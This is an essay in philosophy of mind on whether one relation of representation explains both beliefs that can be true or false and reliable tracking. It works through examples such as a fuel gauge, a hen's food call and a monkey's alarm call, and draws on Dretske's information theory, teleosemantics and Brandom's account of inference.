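# Whether One Notion of Representation Can Explain Both Thinking That Something Is So and Reliable Tracking

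## The question and the terms it needs

In the philosophy of mind, a representation is a state or structure inside a system that is about something. Philosophers and cognitive scientists use the notion to explain both how a state can be true or false, as a belief can, and how a state changes along with the thing it is about and so guides successful behaviour. They disagree over whether a single relation can explain both, and a car dashboard can illustrate the disagreement.

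The needle of a fuel gauge rises and falls with the petrol in the tank. A driver looks at it and thinks that the tank is half full. She is right if the tank is half full and wrong if it isn't, and she could have had the same thought from memory, or because her brother told her, with the gauge disconnected. The question is whether one relation connects both the needle and the thought to the petrol. In *Aspects of Cognitive Representation*, the philosopher Dretske (1984) defined a representational system as any system whose function is to indicate, by its various states, how things stand with some other object, condition or magnitude. Fuel gauges and doorbells fit this definition, and so does a nerve cell that fires in response to an edge in the visual field. Dretske wanted to know how much of perception, knowledge and belief he could explain with such a simple notion.

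### The needle, the petrol and the driver

The physical item that does the representing is the vehicle, and what it conveys is the content. The gauge's vehicle is the angle of the needle. The driver's is presumably a pattern of activity in her brain, and if she texts her brother about the petrol, the vehicle is a string of letters. All three can have the same content, that the tank is half full. Egan holds in *A Deflationary Account of Mental Representation* that a representation has all its effects in a process through its physical make-up. In her usage, a state has content when it represents things to be a certain way, which means there is a condition under which it is accurate. Such content is truth-evaluable, because the state that carries it is correct or incorrect.

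A representation's vehicle alone determines very little about its content. If the E and F on a fuel gauge were swapped, a needle position that used to mean three quarters full would mean a quarter full. Millikan (2021), in *Review of Cummins Representations, Targets and Attitudes*, makes the general point that almost any structure matches almost anything under some rule of projection, so something has to determine which rule applies. She proposes that the consumer does this. The consumer is the part of the system that uses the representation, and natural selection or learning has fitted it to read the representation in one way. This idea is central to theories based on function.

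The target is the thing or condition that a representation should fit on a given occasion. For the needle at eight on Monday morning, it is the level of fuel in this tank at that time. The term comes from the philosopher Robert Cummins, whose *Representations, Targets, and Attitudes* (1996) is the book Millikan was reviewing. He illustrates it with a chess program whose look-ahead routine needs a description of the board as it would stand after a certain series of moves. The routine instead describes a different board, which is a stalemate, and so it rejects a good king move. The target is the position after those moves, and the content is the stalemate. Cummins takes error to be a mismatch between target and content. Error is possible only if the two can vary independently, because if the content fixed the target, every representation would match its target.

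A state misrepresents when its content does not fit its target. For example, a fuel gauge misrepresents when its needle points to half but the tank is a quarter full. The driver may make the same mistake, or she may avoid it because she remembers how far she drove yesterday. She can also misread a gauge that is working perfectly. Her belief and the needle's position have the same target, the amount of fuel in the tank, but either can be wrong when the other is right.

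A state tracks a condition when it varies in step with that condition. Tracking can be measured by how often the state and the condition actually agree, or by what would happen to the state if the condition changed. These measures can give different results. Suppose a car's fuel gauge is stuck at half, and the owner tops up the tank to exactly half every evening. The gauge matches the tank every evening, but it would still read half if the tank were empty.

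Dretske thought that there was no real dispute about the gauge's reference (the tank) and its content (half full), because its construction and the laws that govern it reveal both. But they show only what the needle correlates with, which includes the current in a wire and the height of a float as well as the amount of petrol. On a steep hill, the petrol runs to one end of the tank, and the needle follows the float rather than the amount of petrol. Similarly, Shea (2018) points out in *Representation in Cognitive Science* that a neural state usually correlates most strongly with other neural states, its immediate causes and effects, though researchers take it to represent something out in the world. So the gauge represents petrol because measuring petrol is what it is for, not because the needle correlates most strongly with petrol.

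A sceptic may reply that the gauge has a purpose and a content only because people give it both. The Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Intentionality* (1998) makes this point about books, whose sentences are about things because writers and readers interpret them. The sentences' aboutness is derived, and that of the interpreting minds is original. Engineers and drivers interpret the dial in the same way. The point is fair, and it means that the gauge cannot show where content originally comes from. Nor can all content come from interpretation. As Shea argues, if thoughts too got their content from an interpreter, the interpreter's own thoughts would need another, and so on without end. But derived content still has a vehicle, a target and a way of going wrong, which is all that the definitions need. The dispute is about whether a state in the driver's head can stand in the same relation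 to the petrol as the needle does, with nobody inside to read it.

### Brentano and the mind's directedness

The modern debate goes back to Franz Brentano, who wrote in 1874 that every mental phenomenon has "direction toward an object". The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Intentionality* compares the mind on this picture to a bow with arrows for different targets. Brentano also held that only mental phenomena have this feature, which would rule out the gauge. A remark he added in 1911 is a bigger problem for equating thinking with tracking. When one thing causes another, both must exist, but when someone thinks of something, only the thinker has to. The driver can wonder how full the spare can in the boot is even if there has never been one, and no needle can track the contents of a can that never existed. In *Reliable Misrepresentation and Tracking Theories of Mental Representation*,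 Mendelovici (2012), a critic of tracking theories, allows that they can confine tracking to simple representations and build the rest out of those. The thought of the spare can could then be built from representations of cans and boots, which do exist and can be tracked.

### Three questions about reliability

"Why do representations track their targets reliably?" looks like one question and contains three.

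We explain how the gauge came to be reliable by citing a float, a variable resistor and an engineer who calibrated the dial. For the driver's eyesight, we cite evolution and learning. Schechter, in *Is There a Reliability Challenge for Logic?*, notes that for perception we have at least a sketch of how the faculty works, so that it yields true beliefs, and of how we came to have a reliable one.

A mismatch is an error only if there is something the reading should fit. A fuel gauge that reads half when the tank is empty breaks no law of physics, and its wiring explains that reading as fully as it explains a correct one. Reliability does not supply the missing standard. Mendelovici borrows a contrast from statistics between a reliable test, which gives much the same result each time, and a valid one, which detects what its users intend it to detect. Her example is the SAT, the American university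 admissions test, which may give steady scores because it tracks hours of preparation or parents' income. Similarly, a gauge that always reads a quarter of a tank too high is steady, but every reading is false. Explaining how the gauge became steady does not yet explain what would make it wrong, though someone who has done the first may well believe she has done both.

According to Shea, a central practice in the sciences of the mind is to explain successful behaviour by correct representation and failure by misrepresentation, sometimes including the size of the failure. The driver correctly thinks that she has half a tank, so she passes the last petrol station before the moor and still gets home. A man who thinks it is fifteen minutes earlier than it is misses his train by nearly fifteen minutes. Dretske adds that the features which carry the content must be the ones that control the behaviour.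 A photograph of a black horse can cover a hole in the wall, but a picture of a white cow would cover it equally well, so what the photograph shows doesn't help explain why the hole is hidden.

Correctness and success don't always occur together, either. If the driver learns that the gauge reads a quarter of a tank too high, she can subtract a quarter and get home. The needle still misrepresents the petrol level, but her belief about it is true, and the needle is useful to her because its error is constant. An explanation of success by correct content therefore has to specify whose content is correct, and at which stage between the tank and the steering wheel.

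### Three strengths of the single-notion view

People who hold that one notion covers the needle and the thought may be claiming something quite mild or something very bold.

The mild claim is that there is one concept, so the word "represents" has the same meaning when applied to the needle as when applied to the driver. A critic could refute it by showing that a careful speaker can affirm "this represents that" in the use suited to tracking and deny it in the use suited to thinking, with no change in the facts. Some theorists use the word in ways that come close to this. Egan, in *How to Think about Mental Content*, contrasts "merely representing", as smoke represents fire and tree rings the age of a tree, with a robust notion that allows for misrepresentation, which smoke does not satisfy. Ryder (2009), in *Problems of representation I*, arranges the notions in common use on a scale. On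 the lowest, a dog that gets excited at the word "Walkies!" has a representation as long as it is true that the dog expects a walk. The next notion also requires an identifiable inner state that makes this true. Block (1986), in *Advertisement for a Semantics for Psychology*, complained that students of meaning sharpen the ordinary concept to suit their different purposes and seldom say which aspects of it they are leaving out.

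This evidence shows that the word is used loosely. It does not rule out a sharper concept that covers both the needle and the driver, and Egan's distinction groups them together, because a gauge, unlike smoke, can be wrong. The claim that one concept covers both is also easy to establish, since a theorist can simply define one that does.

The bold claim is that both cases involve one underlying property, so that the relation the needle bears to the petrol also makes the driver's thought true or false. This claim is independent of the previous one. Two concepts of representation might pick out one relation, as "Hesperus" and "Phosphorus" express different ideas of one planet, and one concept might pick out two relations, as "jade" covers two minerals. A state would refute the bold claim if it bore the tracking relation to one thing while its truth-evaluable content concerned another. Mendelovici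 argues that such states are possible. She also grants that many tracking relations hold at once. A migrating bird, for example, may have a state that tracks Florida through one relation and geomagnetic south through another. A critic who shows that one kind of tracking does not determine content must therefore still check that no other kind does.

Egan goes further in a 2025 book, which Orlandi (2026), in *Frances Egan's Deflating Mental Representation*, describes as an alternative to both realism about representation and the idea that it is a fiction. According to Egan, in *Brains Blog precis of Deflating Mental Representation*, treating a state as a representation does not presuppose any substantive relation between the state and what it is about. If she is right, the needle and the driver have no such relation in common, and proposing two relations instead of one meets the same objection.

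An intermediate claim, between the mild one and the bold one, is that a single explanation applies to both gauges and thinkers, but thinkers must meet additional requirements. Dretske's later theory takes this form, as Stich describes it. An inner state indicates some condition. Through conditioning, the state comes to cause a movement because it indicates that condition, and indicating it becomes the state's function. An indicator with that function is a representation, and a representation that helps to shape behaviour is a belief, or at least a "proto-belief". Rupert (2018), in *Representation and mental representation*, likewise defends causal and informational theories of content by proposing what else a physical or computational structure needs to be a mental representation.

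A critic could refute a proposal of this kind by finding truth-evaluable thoughts whose explanation does not involve tracking, or by showing that the added conditions already presuppose content, which would make the explanation circular. Godfrey-Smith (1992), in *Indication and adaptation*, argued that Dretske's combination of correlation and function fails to produce representation, though he thought the failure pointed towards a better theory. Martin Davies, in a remark that Shea prints at the front of his book, expected correlation and function to do fairly well for states below the level of belief but probably not for beliefs. Lockery and Stich (1989) suggested that significantly different notions of representation may each have a role in explaining intelligent behaviour. That would count against a single explanation only if each notion accounted for something that the other, with conditions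 added, could not.

One relation still explains both tracking and thought if the added conditions only determine which tracking states count as thoughts. It doesn't if the conditions are needed to make those states capable of being true or false.

On the single-notion view, one representation relation explains both truth-evaluable content and successful tracking. On the split view, explaining them takes two relations, neither of which reduces to the other. On the layered view, tracking is basic, and truth-evaluable thought is tracking plus further conditions.

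## What it takes to think that something is so

A fuel gauge and a driver's thought can both be wrong about how much petrol is left, so the possibility of error does not distinguish thinking from measuring. Philosophers who want to distinguish them have proposed further conditions. A thinker takes some particular thing to be a certain way. She represents it in one way rather than another, and she can recombine the parts of her thought into other thoughts. She commits herself to the thought instead of merely considering it, has reasons for it, and draws consequences from it. How well a single relation can explain both the gauge's reading and the driver's thought depends on how many of these conditions a thought has to meet.

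### Correctness, truth and accuracy

A state has a correctness condition if things must be a certain way for it to be correct, and might not be that way. Mann and Pain (2022), in *Teleosemantics and the hard problem of content*, give the example of a frog that snaps at moving dots. Evolution fitted the frog's visual signal and snapping reflex to each other, and they do their job when the dot is a fly. So the signal is true if the dot is a fly and false if it is a shadow.

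Tree rings don't meet this condition. The number of rings usually matches a tree's age because of the way wood grows, but freak weather can make the two differ. Wilson (2018) says in *Are the Senses Silent?* that it would then be odd to say that the rings misrepresent the age. They don't represent it, and any mistake is made by the person who counts them.

"Correct" can mean true or accurate. The sentence "The bridge is north of the church" is either true or false, with no degrees in between, but a map can be more or less accurate. Suppose that three maps show the bridge 5, 50 and 500 metres from its real position. None is perfectly accurate, but the first is far more accurate than the last, and the difference matters to a walker in fog. To get a claim that is true or false from a map, she has to add a tolerance, for example by claiming that the bridge is within 100 metres of the mark. That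 claim is true of the first two maps and false of the last, but it doesn't show that the first is more accurate than the second.

Wilson allows that representing things as so may require only accuracy, which comes in degrees. That makes it easier to give one account of the gauge and the driver. A needle that points to half when the tank is 48 per cent full is slightly inaccurate, whereas the driver's thought that she has enough petrol to get home is true or false. If a thought must be true or false, anyone who counts the needle's position as a thought has to say how far out the needle can be before that thought is false. The natural answer is that it depends on what drivers need, so the standard comes from the needle's use. But accuracy also explains things that truth cannot. Saying only that the man who missed his train had a false belief about the time does not explain how late he was.

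### Taking something to be some way

To predicate is to say or think of something that it is a certain way. In *Where Words Fail*, the philosopher Charles Travis analyses the thought that Sid smokes into two elements. One makes the thought's truth depend on how Sid is, and the other makes it depend on which objects are smokers. The second element is general because any number of people could be smokers. The whole thought is general too. Wallage (2020) explains in *Charles Travis on Truth and Perception* that indefinitely many different circumstances would make any one thought true. For example, the thought that Sid smokes would be true whether he smoked a pipe in Leeds or cigars in Lisbon.

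Someone who judges that a flower has five petals meets this condition. In *Intentionally Suffering?*, Travis takes this example from the logician Gottlob Frege. The petals are in the garden and form images on her retinas, but the fact that the flower has five petals is not located anywhere and forms no image. To recognise that fact, she has to not only see the flower but also bring it under a generality, which takes a capacity for thought. In *The Silence of the Senses*, Travis (2004) argues that perceptual experience represents nothing as so, except when perceivers represent something to themselves. On this view, an experience can mislead people, but it is neither true nor false.

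Daniel Hutto and Erik Myin, who deny that the most basic minds have content, use this condition against states much simpler than conscious experience. They object that such states may guide an animal's responses without having the function of saying that "things stand thus and so", a phrase that Mann and Pain trace to Travis. It is doubtful that Travis's argument extends to these simpler states, because it concerns what a conscious perceiver can recognise. Wilson points out that it does not rule out representations in the brain that the perceiver is unaware of.

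Whether a fuel gauge predicates depends on how strictly we read the condition. The content of the needle's position can be divided into a tank and a level, but the needle's angle corresponds only to the level, and the wiring determines which tank it is. The gauge predicates if its content only has to divide in two, but not if separate parts of the representational vehicle have to stand for the tank and the level, as the words "Sid" and "smokes" stand for a person and what he does. Speaks (2007), in *Intentionality*, describes a similar choice about beliefs. Some theorists think the belief that grass is green has one part for grass and another for green, while others think the state has its content as a whole.

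### One thing in two ways

People can think of the same thing in different ways without realising that it is the same thing. In the usual test for this, which Speaks sets out, we replace one expression in a sentence with another for the same thing and see whether the sentence can change from true to false. Suppose Dolly is the world's most famous sheep, but John has never heard of her. "John believes that the world's most famous sheep is famous" can then be true while "John believes that Dolly is famous" is false. Philosophers call this feature intensionality, spelt with an "s". The thick blue line on a map of South Bend appears to lack it, because if the line represents the St Joseph River, it does so whatever name we use for the river.

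In Travis's example in *Intentionally Suffering?*, someone who sees a toad on a lotus leaf also sees the toad that Princess Elisabeth kissed, if it is the same toad. But she can perhaps see *that* this toad is on the leaf without seeing that the toad Princess Elisabeth kissed is there.

This condition is a problem for a theory based on tracking, because a state that varies with the toad also varies with the toad that Princess Elisabeth kissed, if the two are the same toad. Mann and Pain therefore reject the condition. They agree that a theory of content based on function has to explain how states can be true or false, but they don't think it has to explain how one state of affairs can have several guises. They think Ruth Millikan's theory can solve the puzzles about belief without guises.

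The examples in Speaks give them some support. Philosophers usually assume that all and only the animals with hearts have kidneys. Yet it may be true that mammals are more prone to heart failure than flatworms because they have hearts, and false that this is because they have kidneys. The sentence about heart failure therefore passes the test, although it has nothing to do with representation. The sentence about the map fails, even though it describes a representation. So sensitivity to substitution is a poor test for being about something, though it may still be a mark of belief.

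### Recombining the parts

In *The Varieties of Reference*, published in 1982 after his death, Gareth Evans proposed the generality constraint. Under this constraint, someone who can think that *a* is *F* must also be able to think that *a* is *G*, for every property *G* she has a conception of, and that *b* is *F*, for every other thing *b* she can think about. For example, a driver who can think that the tank is half full and that the bottle is green can also think that the bottle is half full.

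Her gauge fails the constraint. It has a position for every level of petrol, but none for rust in the tank or for the level in the next car. The honeybee's waggle dance does better because it can combine many directions with many distances, but no dance conveys that the flowers in a given direction are blue.

*The generality of particular thought* raises objections to two arguments for Evans's constraint and offers a new argument for a weaker one. How much weaker the constraint should be matters a good deal for whether animals count as thinkers. If a thinker needs only some range of combinations, a dog may have enough, and there may be no sharp line between the dog and the bee.

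### Committing to a content

A belief and a hope can have the same content. *Problems of representation II* (Ryder, 2009) gives the example of the proposition that the sun is bright, which John may believe or hope, and which a sentence in English or French can express. So something other than its content must make John's state a belief.

The driver is committed to the thought that she has half a tank, since that thought is why she passes the last petrol station. If she supposes for the sake of argument that the tank is full and it turns out to be a quarter full, her supposition is false, but she has made no mistake because she never thought it was true.

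It is harder to say whether commitment requires the ability to withhold it. A person wearing inverting lenses can decline to believe that the world is the way it looks, but a frog presumably can't doubt its signal. We could say that the frog is always committed, or that it never is because it can't withhold commitment.

Millikan (1995), in *Pushmi-Pullyu Representations*, holds that no representation has content apart from some mood or attitude, such as describing or directing. If so, the ability to entertain a content without commitment does not come before commitment, and may come after it. Millikan cites the neuroscientist Marc Jeannerod's suggestion that people imagine an action without performing it by inhibiting the normal connections to the motor pathways. This suggests that holding back is the more advanced ability, at least for actions, and that the frog lacks it.

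The philosopher John Haugeland required a different kind of commitment. As Mann and Pain describe his view, thinkers must expect objects to have coherent features and to change only in consistent ways. Someone who thinks that a butterfly is yellow can check by looking at it, using a colorimeter or analysing its cells chemically, and expects the results to agree. A frog has no such expectations about flies. Mann and Pain reply that Haugeland does not show that this commitment comes from anything other than function, since learning and culture can also give states functions.

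### Reasons and consequences

In *Making It Explicit* (1994), Robert Brandom explains assertion through what speakers owe each other. A woman who asserts that a ball is red commits herself to the claim and must defend it if challenged. She also entitles her hearers to repeat the claim and draw conclusions from it. The participants keep score of what each speaker has committed herself to and what she is entitled to claim.

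On this account, the content of the claim depends on its place among other claims. "The ball is red" follows from "The ball is scarlet", implies "The ball is coloured" and rules out "The ball is green all over". Brandom treats belief the same way. To think that the ball is red, the woman has to grasp these connections, at least in practice. Huw Price later used Brandom's account to separate a claim's role in inference from tracking the environment.

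Brandom uses a parrot as an example of something that responds to red things without thinking that they are red. The parrot may say "red" in front of red things as reliably as any person, but it doesn't treat "red" as a reason for saying "coloured" or as ruling out "green".

A related condition applies within a single mind. Knoll (2015), in *The Explanatory Role of Intentional Content in Cognitive Science*, distinguishes mental processes by how open they are to revision. In an "isotropic" process, any information the thinker has could turn out to be relevant. Knoll argues that cognitive scientists need content to classify the states in isotropic processes, but can explain many processes that are not isotropic, including early stages of perception, as computation without content. The states in those processes might still have content, since his claim is only about explanation. One of his examples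 of an isotropic process is the processing of speech sounds. Nobody asks for reasons in that process, so a state can be sensitive to other information without belonging to a social practice.

### A thermometer, a parrot, a dog and a hen

Millikan borrows an example from Elizabeth Anscombe to distinguish describing from directing. When a grocery list is used for shopping, the contents of the bag should match the list, but when it is used as an inventory, the list should match the contents of the bag. Millikan argues that some representations describe and direct at once. She calls them pushmi-pullyu representations, after the animal in the Doctor Dolittle stories that faces both ways.

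When a hen gives her food call, the chicks come and eat. The call's function is to bring them to the food, so it directs them to come. It succeeds only if there is food, so it also describes the place as having food now. The chicks presumably go without first forming a belief about food, recalling that they want some and concluding that they should go.

The table sets the hen's call beside the three other cases.

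| Condition | Thermometer | Parrot trained to say "red" | Dog expecting food | Hen's food call |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness | Yes, in degrees, by its users' standard | Yes for the word, unclear for the bird's state | Yes | Yes, both as description and as direction |
| Taking something to be some way | Only on the loose reading | Only on the loose reading | Probably | Only on the loose reading |
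| One thing in two ways | No | No sign of it | Possibly | No |
| Recombination | No | No | Some | No |
| Commitment | No | Doubtful | Yes, if acting on it is enough | Yes, if acting on it is enough |
| Reasons and consequences | No | No | Revises its expectation, but gives no reasons | No |

In Ryder's example, a column of alcohol 3.5 centimetres high indicates 10°C. If some of the alcohol leaks through a hole in the glass, the column may stand at that height when the air is at 12°C. The reading is then wrong, because people use the instrument to measure temperature. But the thermometer cannot represent 10°C differently from 50°F, which is the same temperature.

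If the parrot calls a green ball "red", it has used the wrong word by the rules of English. But if the trainer rewards the bird with nuts, the state that makes it speak may have acquired the function of getting nuts. It is then unclear whether that state is correct when something is red or when a nut is on its way.

A dog that hears someone opening a tin may run to its bowl, and its expectation is wrong if the tin contains tomatoes. It is harder to say exactly what the dog expects. Ryder asks whether a sighted person, a blind person, a robot, a chimpanzee and a dog could all share the belief that a certain stop sign is red. Their states clearly differ, but it isn't obvious which differences are in content. Behaviour can provide some evidence. If a dog barks at its owner in a strange hat and greets her once it has smelt her, it may well have two ways of representing her.

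The hen's call meets few of the conditions, and Millikan doesn't claim that it amounts to a belief. Her example of a purely descriptive state is the belief that there is an umbrella in the hall closet. This belief helps a person stay dry only if she combines it with a desire to keep off the rain, and it can also help her work out whether Susan has returned the umbrella. An animal must therefore be capable of at least some practical inference before it can use states that only describe. A theorist who requires very little for representation can still require more for belief.

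In *Teleosemantics and Pushmi-Pullyu Representations*, Artiga argues that if simple representations both describe and direct, the central principles of function-based theories imply that all representations do both. If he is right, those theories can't separate beliefs from simpler states by saying that beliefs only describe.

### How the list bears on the split

Mann and Pain, following Millikan, hold that the only requirement for a state to have content is that it can be correct or incorrect. The frog's signal, the hen's call and the driver's thought all meet this requirement, so their account does not obviously need a second representation relation.

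Travis also requires predication, and Evans requires recombination. If a state must have separate parts to meet these conditions, the frog and the hen no longer qualify. But tracking could still supply the content of the parts. One part of the driver's thought might track the tank and another might track being half full. This would fit the layered view. Requiring commitment need not change this, if commitment consists in how the thinker uses the state.

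Hutto and Myin require that a state with content represent its object under some guise. Two thoughts can then differ in content even though they track the same toad, so which toad they track can't fully explain their content. Brandom's requirement separates thinking from tracking even further. The parrot tracks red as well as the woman does, but only she thinks that the ball is red. Reliable responses still matter in his account, but the difference between her and the parrot lies in relations among claims.

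The case for a split therefore gets stronger as the list of requirements gets longer, though some additions matter more than others. Guises and inferential connections make content depend on something other than the object tracked, while recombination mainly requires that the tracking state have more structure. A critic with a short list may also want a split, arguing that biology can't supply even conditions of correctness. Michael Rescorla denies that a well-functioning match between signals and the world is enough for truth conditions. Mann and Pain complain that he doesn't say what else is necessary.

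### Thought without language

Defenders of a short list can reply that a long one describes human language, and that thought needn't have all the features of the sentences we use to report it. The substitution test is a test on sentences. If "The dog expects food" becomes misleading when we replace "food" with "the cheapest brand in the supermarket", the problem may be with our description, and the dog's state needn't contain any guise. Similarly, defending a claim against a challenge is something speakers do.

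Ryder offers a principle that strengthens this reply. If a theory implies that we are usually radically mistaken about the contents of other people's mental states, and cannot explain why, it is either false or about something else. We attribute beliefs to infants and dogs all the time, so a condition that rules out all of these attributions needs a good explanation of why we are so wrong. Brandom can answer that we describe infants and dogs by analogy with speakers, and that the analogy is useful but not literally true.

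The reply is weaker against recombination. A dog may expect food and walks from its owner but only food from the neighbour. If it can learn that the neighbour now gives walks and adjust what it does with each person, the best explanation may be that it represents people separately from what they provide. Sentences have that kind of structure, but other things may have it too.

Someone who drops the conditions that come from language still has to distinguish a thought from a reaction. Millikan suggests one way: storing information that an animal has no immediate use for is more advanced than using states that lead directly to action, such as the signal that guides a frog's snap. If a dog sees where a bone falls when it isn't hungry and digs there the next morning, it has stored information it had no use for at the time.

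## What it takes to have a target and to track it reliably

A dog that digs up its bone in the morning succeeds because where it digs depends on where the bone fell. If the bone had fallen by the shed, the dog would have dug there. Tracking is this kind of dependence. Different ways of measuring it can give different results for the same signal. None of them determines what the signal should match, so a philosopher who wants to explain mistakes needs something more.

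### Two probabilities and a measure of information

Suppose a monkey gives an alarm call when it detects a predator. The conditional probability that it calls, given that a predator is there, measures how well it detects predators. The conditional probability that a predator is there, given that it calls, measures how far its neighbours can rely on a call. A monkey that called all day would never miss a predator, but its neighbours could hardly rely on its calls.

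Mutual information takes calls and silences into account together. Claude Shannon introduced it in 1948 in his mathematical theory of communication. It measures, as Scarantino explains in *Information as a Probabilistic Difference Maker*, how much a signal reduces uncertainty about its source on average. For a state S and a condition C, the formula is:

I(S; C) = Σ p(s, c) · log₂ [ p(s, c) / ( p(s) · p(c) ) ]

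Here p(s, c) is the probability that the state takes the value s while the condition takes the value c, and p(s) and p(c) are the probabilities of each on its own. The sum runs over every pair of values. If the state and the condition are independent, the fraction is always 1, its logarithm is 0, and the mutual information is 0 bits. Learning how a fair coin landed gives 1 bit of information. Mutual information is symmetrical, so calls carry as much information about predators as predators do about calls.

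### One alarm in numbers

Let a predator be present on 1% of occasions. The alarm sounds on 95% of those occasions and on 10% of the others. Over 10,000 occasions, we should expect these numbers:

| | Alarm | Silence | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Predator | 95 | 5 | 100 |
| No predator | 990 | 8,910 | 9,900 |
| Total | 1,085 | 8,915 | 10,000 |

The alarm sounds 1,085 times, and a predator is present on 95 of them, or about 9%. The monkey detects 95% of predators, but most of its alarms are false because predators are rare. In a forest where predators were present on 20% of occasions, the same monkey would be right about 70% of the times it called.

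The mutual information is about 0.03 bits, roughly a third of the 0.08 bits that a perfect alarm would carry. That maximum is low because a listener who knows how rare predators are has little uncertainty to begin with. Mutual information is an average, so it doesn't show how much a single call can matter. Scarantino recommends measuring an individual signal by how much it changes the probability of a condition, again on a logarithmic scale. An alarm raises the probability of a predator nearly ninefold, which is about 3.1 bits.

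Whether the neighbours should run depends on how much harm each kind of mistake does. Suppose a needless flight does 1 unit of harm, a missed predator does 100, and running from a real predator does none. Over the 10,000 occasions, monkeys that never run suffer 10,000 units of harm, and monkeys that always run suffer 9,900. Those that run only when they hear the alarm suffer 1,490, from five misses and 990 needless flights. So the neighbours do much better by heeding the alarm, even though more than nine in ten alarms are false.

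Being informative, being usually right and being useful are therefore different properties. If we count silence as a report that no predator is there, a monkey that never called would be right on 99% of occasions, while the working alarm is right on only 90%. But the monkey's constant silence would carry no information about predators and would not help other monkeys escape them.

An informative alarm can also be useless. If a miss were only five times as bad as a needless flight, monkeys that ignored the alarm would lose 500 units and monkeys that heeded it would lose 1,015, even though it would still carry 0.03 bits of information. An alarm stuck permanently on would carry no information and be right 1% of the time, but it could still be useful. If a miss meant losing 1,000 units and the monkeys never ran unless something frightened them, it would reduce their losses from 100,000 to 9,900.

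In *More about Error*, a chapter of his 1996 book, Cummins similarly distinguishes how accurate a representation is from how effective it is. A field mouse that mistakes a crow for a hawk wastes a little energy, but one that mistakes a hawk for a crow may die. Since crows greatly outnumber hawks, a fast recognition system with many false alarms and no misses may serve the mouse better than a slower, more accurate one. But Cummins attributes this effectiveness to the system and not to the false alarms, since the mouse gains nothing by representing a crow as a hawk.

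### Dretske's theory of information

On the strictest account of information, from Dretske's 1981 book *Knowledge and the Flow of Information*, the monkey's alarm carries no information that a predator is present, even when one is. Dretske (1983) writes in *Précis of Knowledge and the Flow of Information* that a signal carries the information that something is *F* only if the probability that it is *F* is 1 given the signal and what the receiver already knows, but less than 1 without the signal. The receiver's knowledge matters because it can rule out possibilities. Someone who knows that John is at the gym, the bar or the office can learn that he is at the bar by being told only that he isn't at the gym or the office.

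Dretske had three reasons for demanding certainty. First, if a probability of 0.9 were enough, a signal could carry the information that a ball is red, with probability 0.91, and the information that it is wooden, also with probability 0.91, without carrying the information that it is red and wooden. Second, information could be lost in transmission even though each step met the threshold. If one signal makes a second 91% likely, and the second makes a fact 91% likely, the first may make the fact only about 83% likely. Third, if someone draws a ball at random from a bag of 94 red balls and 6 white ones, we don't know that it is red before we look. Dretske saw no reason to think that we have the information that it is red, and he could find no threshold below certainty that wasn't arbitrary.

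In *Probability and information*, Suppes thought that Dretske was wrong to demand certainty, but that the mistake wasn't fatal to his project. Dretske defended the demand by arguing that we always take some conditions for granted when we assess a channel of information. A voltmeter's spring could in principle turn to putty, but we don't count that as a possibility when we read the voltage from the needle. Scarantino replies that many sources of error are much less exotic. A ringing doorbell doesn't guarantee that there is a visitor, because children sometimes ring and run away. The monkey's 990 false alarms are also an ordinary part of how it works.

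Scarantino thinks that Dretske combined two things that we should measure separately: how much a signal changes the probability of a condition, and how probable the condition is given the signal. The alarm makes a predator much more probable than before, but still not very probable. This seems a better description than saying that the alarm carries no information about predators, which wouldn't explain why monkeys do better when they listen to it.

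Dretske's other requirement, that the signal depend on the condition by law, is easier to defend. If my telephone rings whenever yours does, but only by coincidence, it carries no information about yours, however long the coincidence lasts. If our rooms are both at 22°C, the thermometer in mine carries information only about my room, because it would still have read 22°C if yours had been colder. Scarantino reports that Dretske later relaxed this requirement too, and asked only that something other than chance explain the correlation.

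Lawful dependence is also more fine-grained than frequency. Suppose every sphere in a certain house happens to be plastic. A visual state may then depend on an object's being a sphere without depending on its being plastic, even though the state occurs just as often with plastic spheres as with spheres. Dretske pointed out that information therefore has a little of belief's sensitivity to description. But if two properties always go together by law, no signal can carry information about the first without carrying information about the second, whereas someone can believe that a thing has the first and doubt that it has the second.

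The biggest difference between information and belief is that information, as Dretske defines it, is never false. A signal carries the information that a predator is near only if one is. His theory therefore explains well what a state tracks when tracking succeeds, but a false belief must have content even when the relevant information is missing. In 1981 Dretske proposed that a state gets this content during learning.

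### Matching structures

Probability and information concern how often states and conditions go together. Another approach looks at how a whole set of states relates to a whole set of conditions. Shea (2013), in *Millikan's Isomorphism Requirement*, illustrates this with a music class in which each parent brings one child. The parents sit in a circle with their children beside them, in the same order. If we pair each child with its parent, the child to the left of Anna is paired with the adult to the left of Anna's parent, and the same holds for every other child. So we can tell which adults sit next to each other by looking only at the children.

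Two sets correspond structurally when we can pair their members one to one so that a relation within the first set matches a relation within the second. If *m* takes each state to its condition, *f* is an operation on the states and *g* is an operation on the conditions, the correspondence requires that *m*(*f*(*x*)) = *g*(*m*(*x*)) for every state *x*. In the honeybee's waggle dance, turning the dance by 10 degrees corresponds to turning the direction of the nectar by 10 degrees. Millikan emphasises that the structure lies in the relations between possible dances. No part of a dance changes to show where the hive is, because every dance concerns the hive.

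We can almost always find some correspondence of this kind. Shea shows that if two sets have the same number of members, there are many ways to pair their members, and for any relation on the first set, some relation on the second will match it. We could pair each child with an adult at random and still find a relation among the adults that matched "left of" among the children, though it would be a strange one. The claim that two sets correspond is substantial only if we specify the relations beforehand, for example by requiring "left of" among the children to match "left of" among the adults.

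Even a natural correspondence doesn't guarantee success. If every dance in a hive pointed 10 degrees too far to the right, turning a dance would still correspond to turning the direction of the nectar, and the dances would carry as much information about the nectar as before. But bees that read them in the ordinary way would miss the flowers. Likewise, if the monkey fell silent whenever it now calls, and called whenever it is now silent, the mutual information would still be 0.03 bits. To count the bees' dances or the monkey's calls as wrong, we need to know which dance belongs with which direction, and what a call is supposed to accompany.

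### Why correlation doesn't select a target

The obvious proposal, that a state represents whatever it correlates with most strongly, can make error impossible. Suppose a large dark shape moving overhead triggers the monkey's call, and the monkey calls when and only when it sees one. Its calls then carry about 0.5 bits of information about dark shapes, compared with 0.03 bits about predators. By Dretske's definition, each call also carries the information that there is a dark shape overhead, because the probability of one, given the call, is 1. If the strongest correlation determined what the call represents, the call would represent dark shapes, and the monkey would never give a false alarm.

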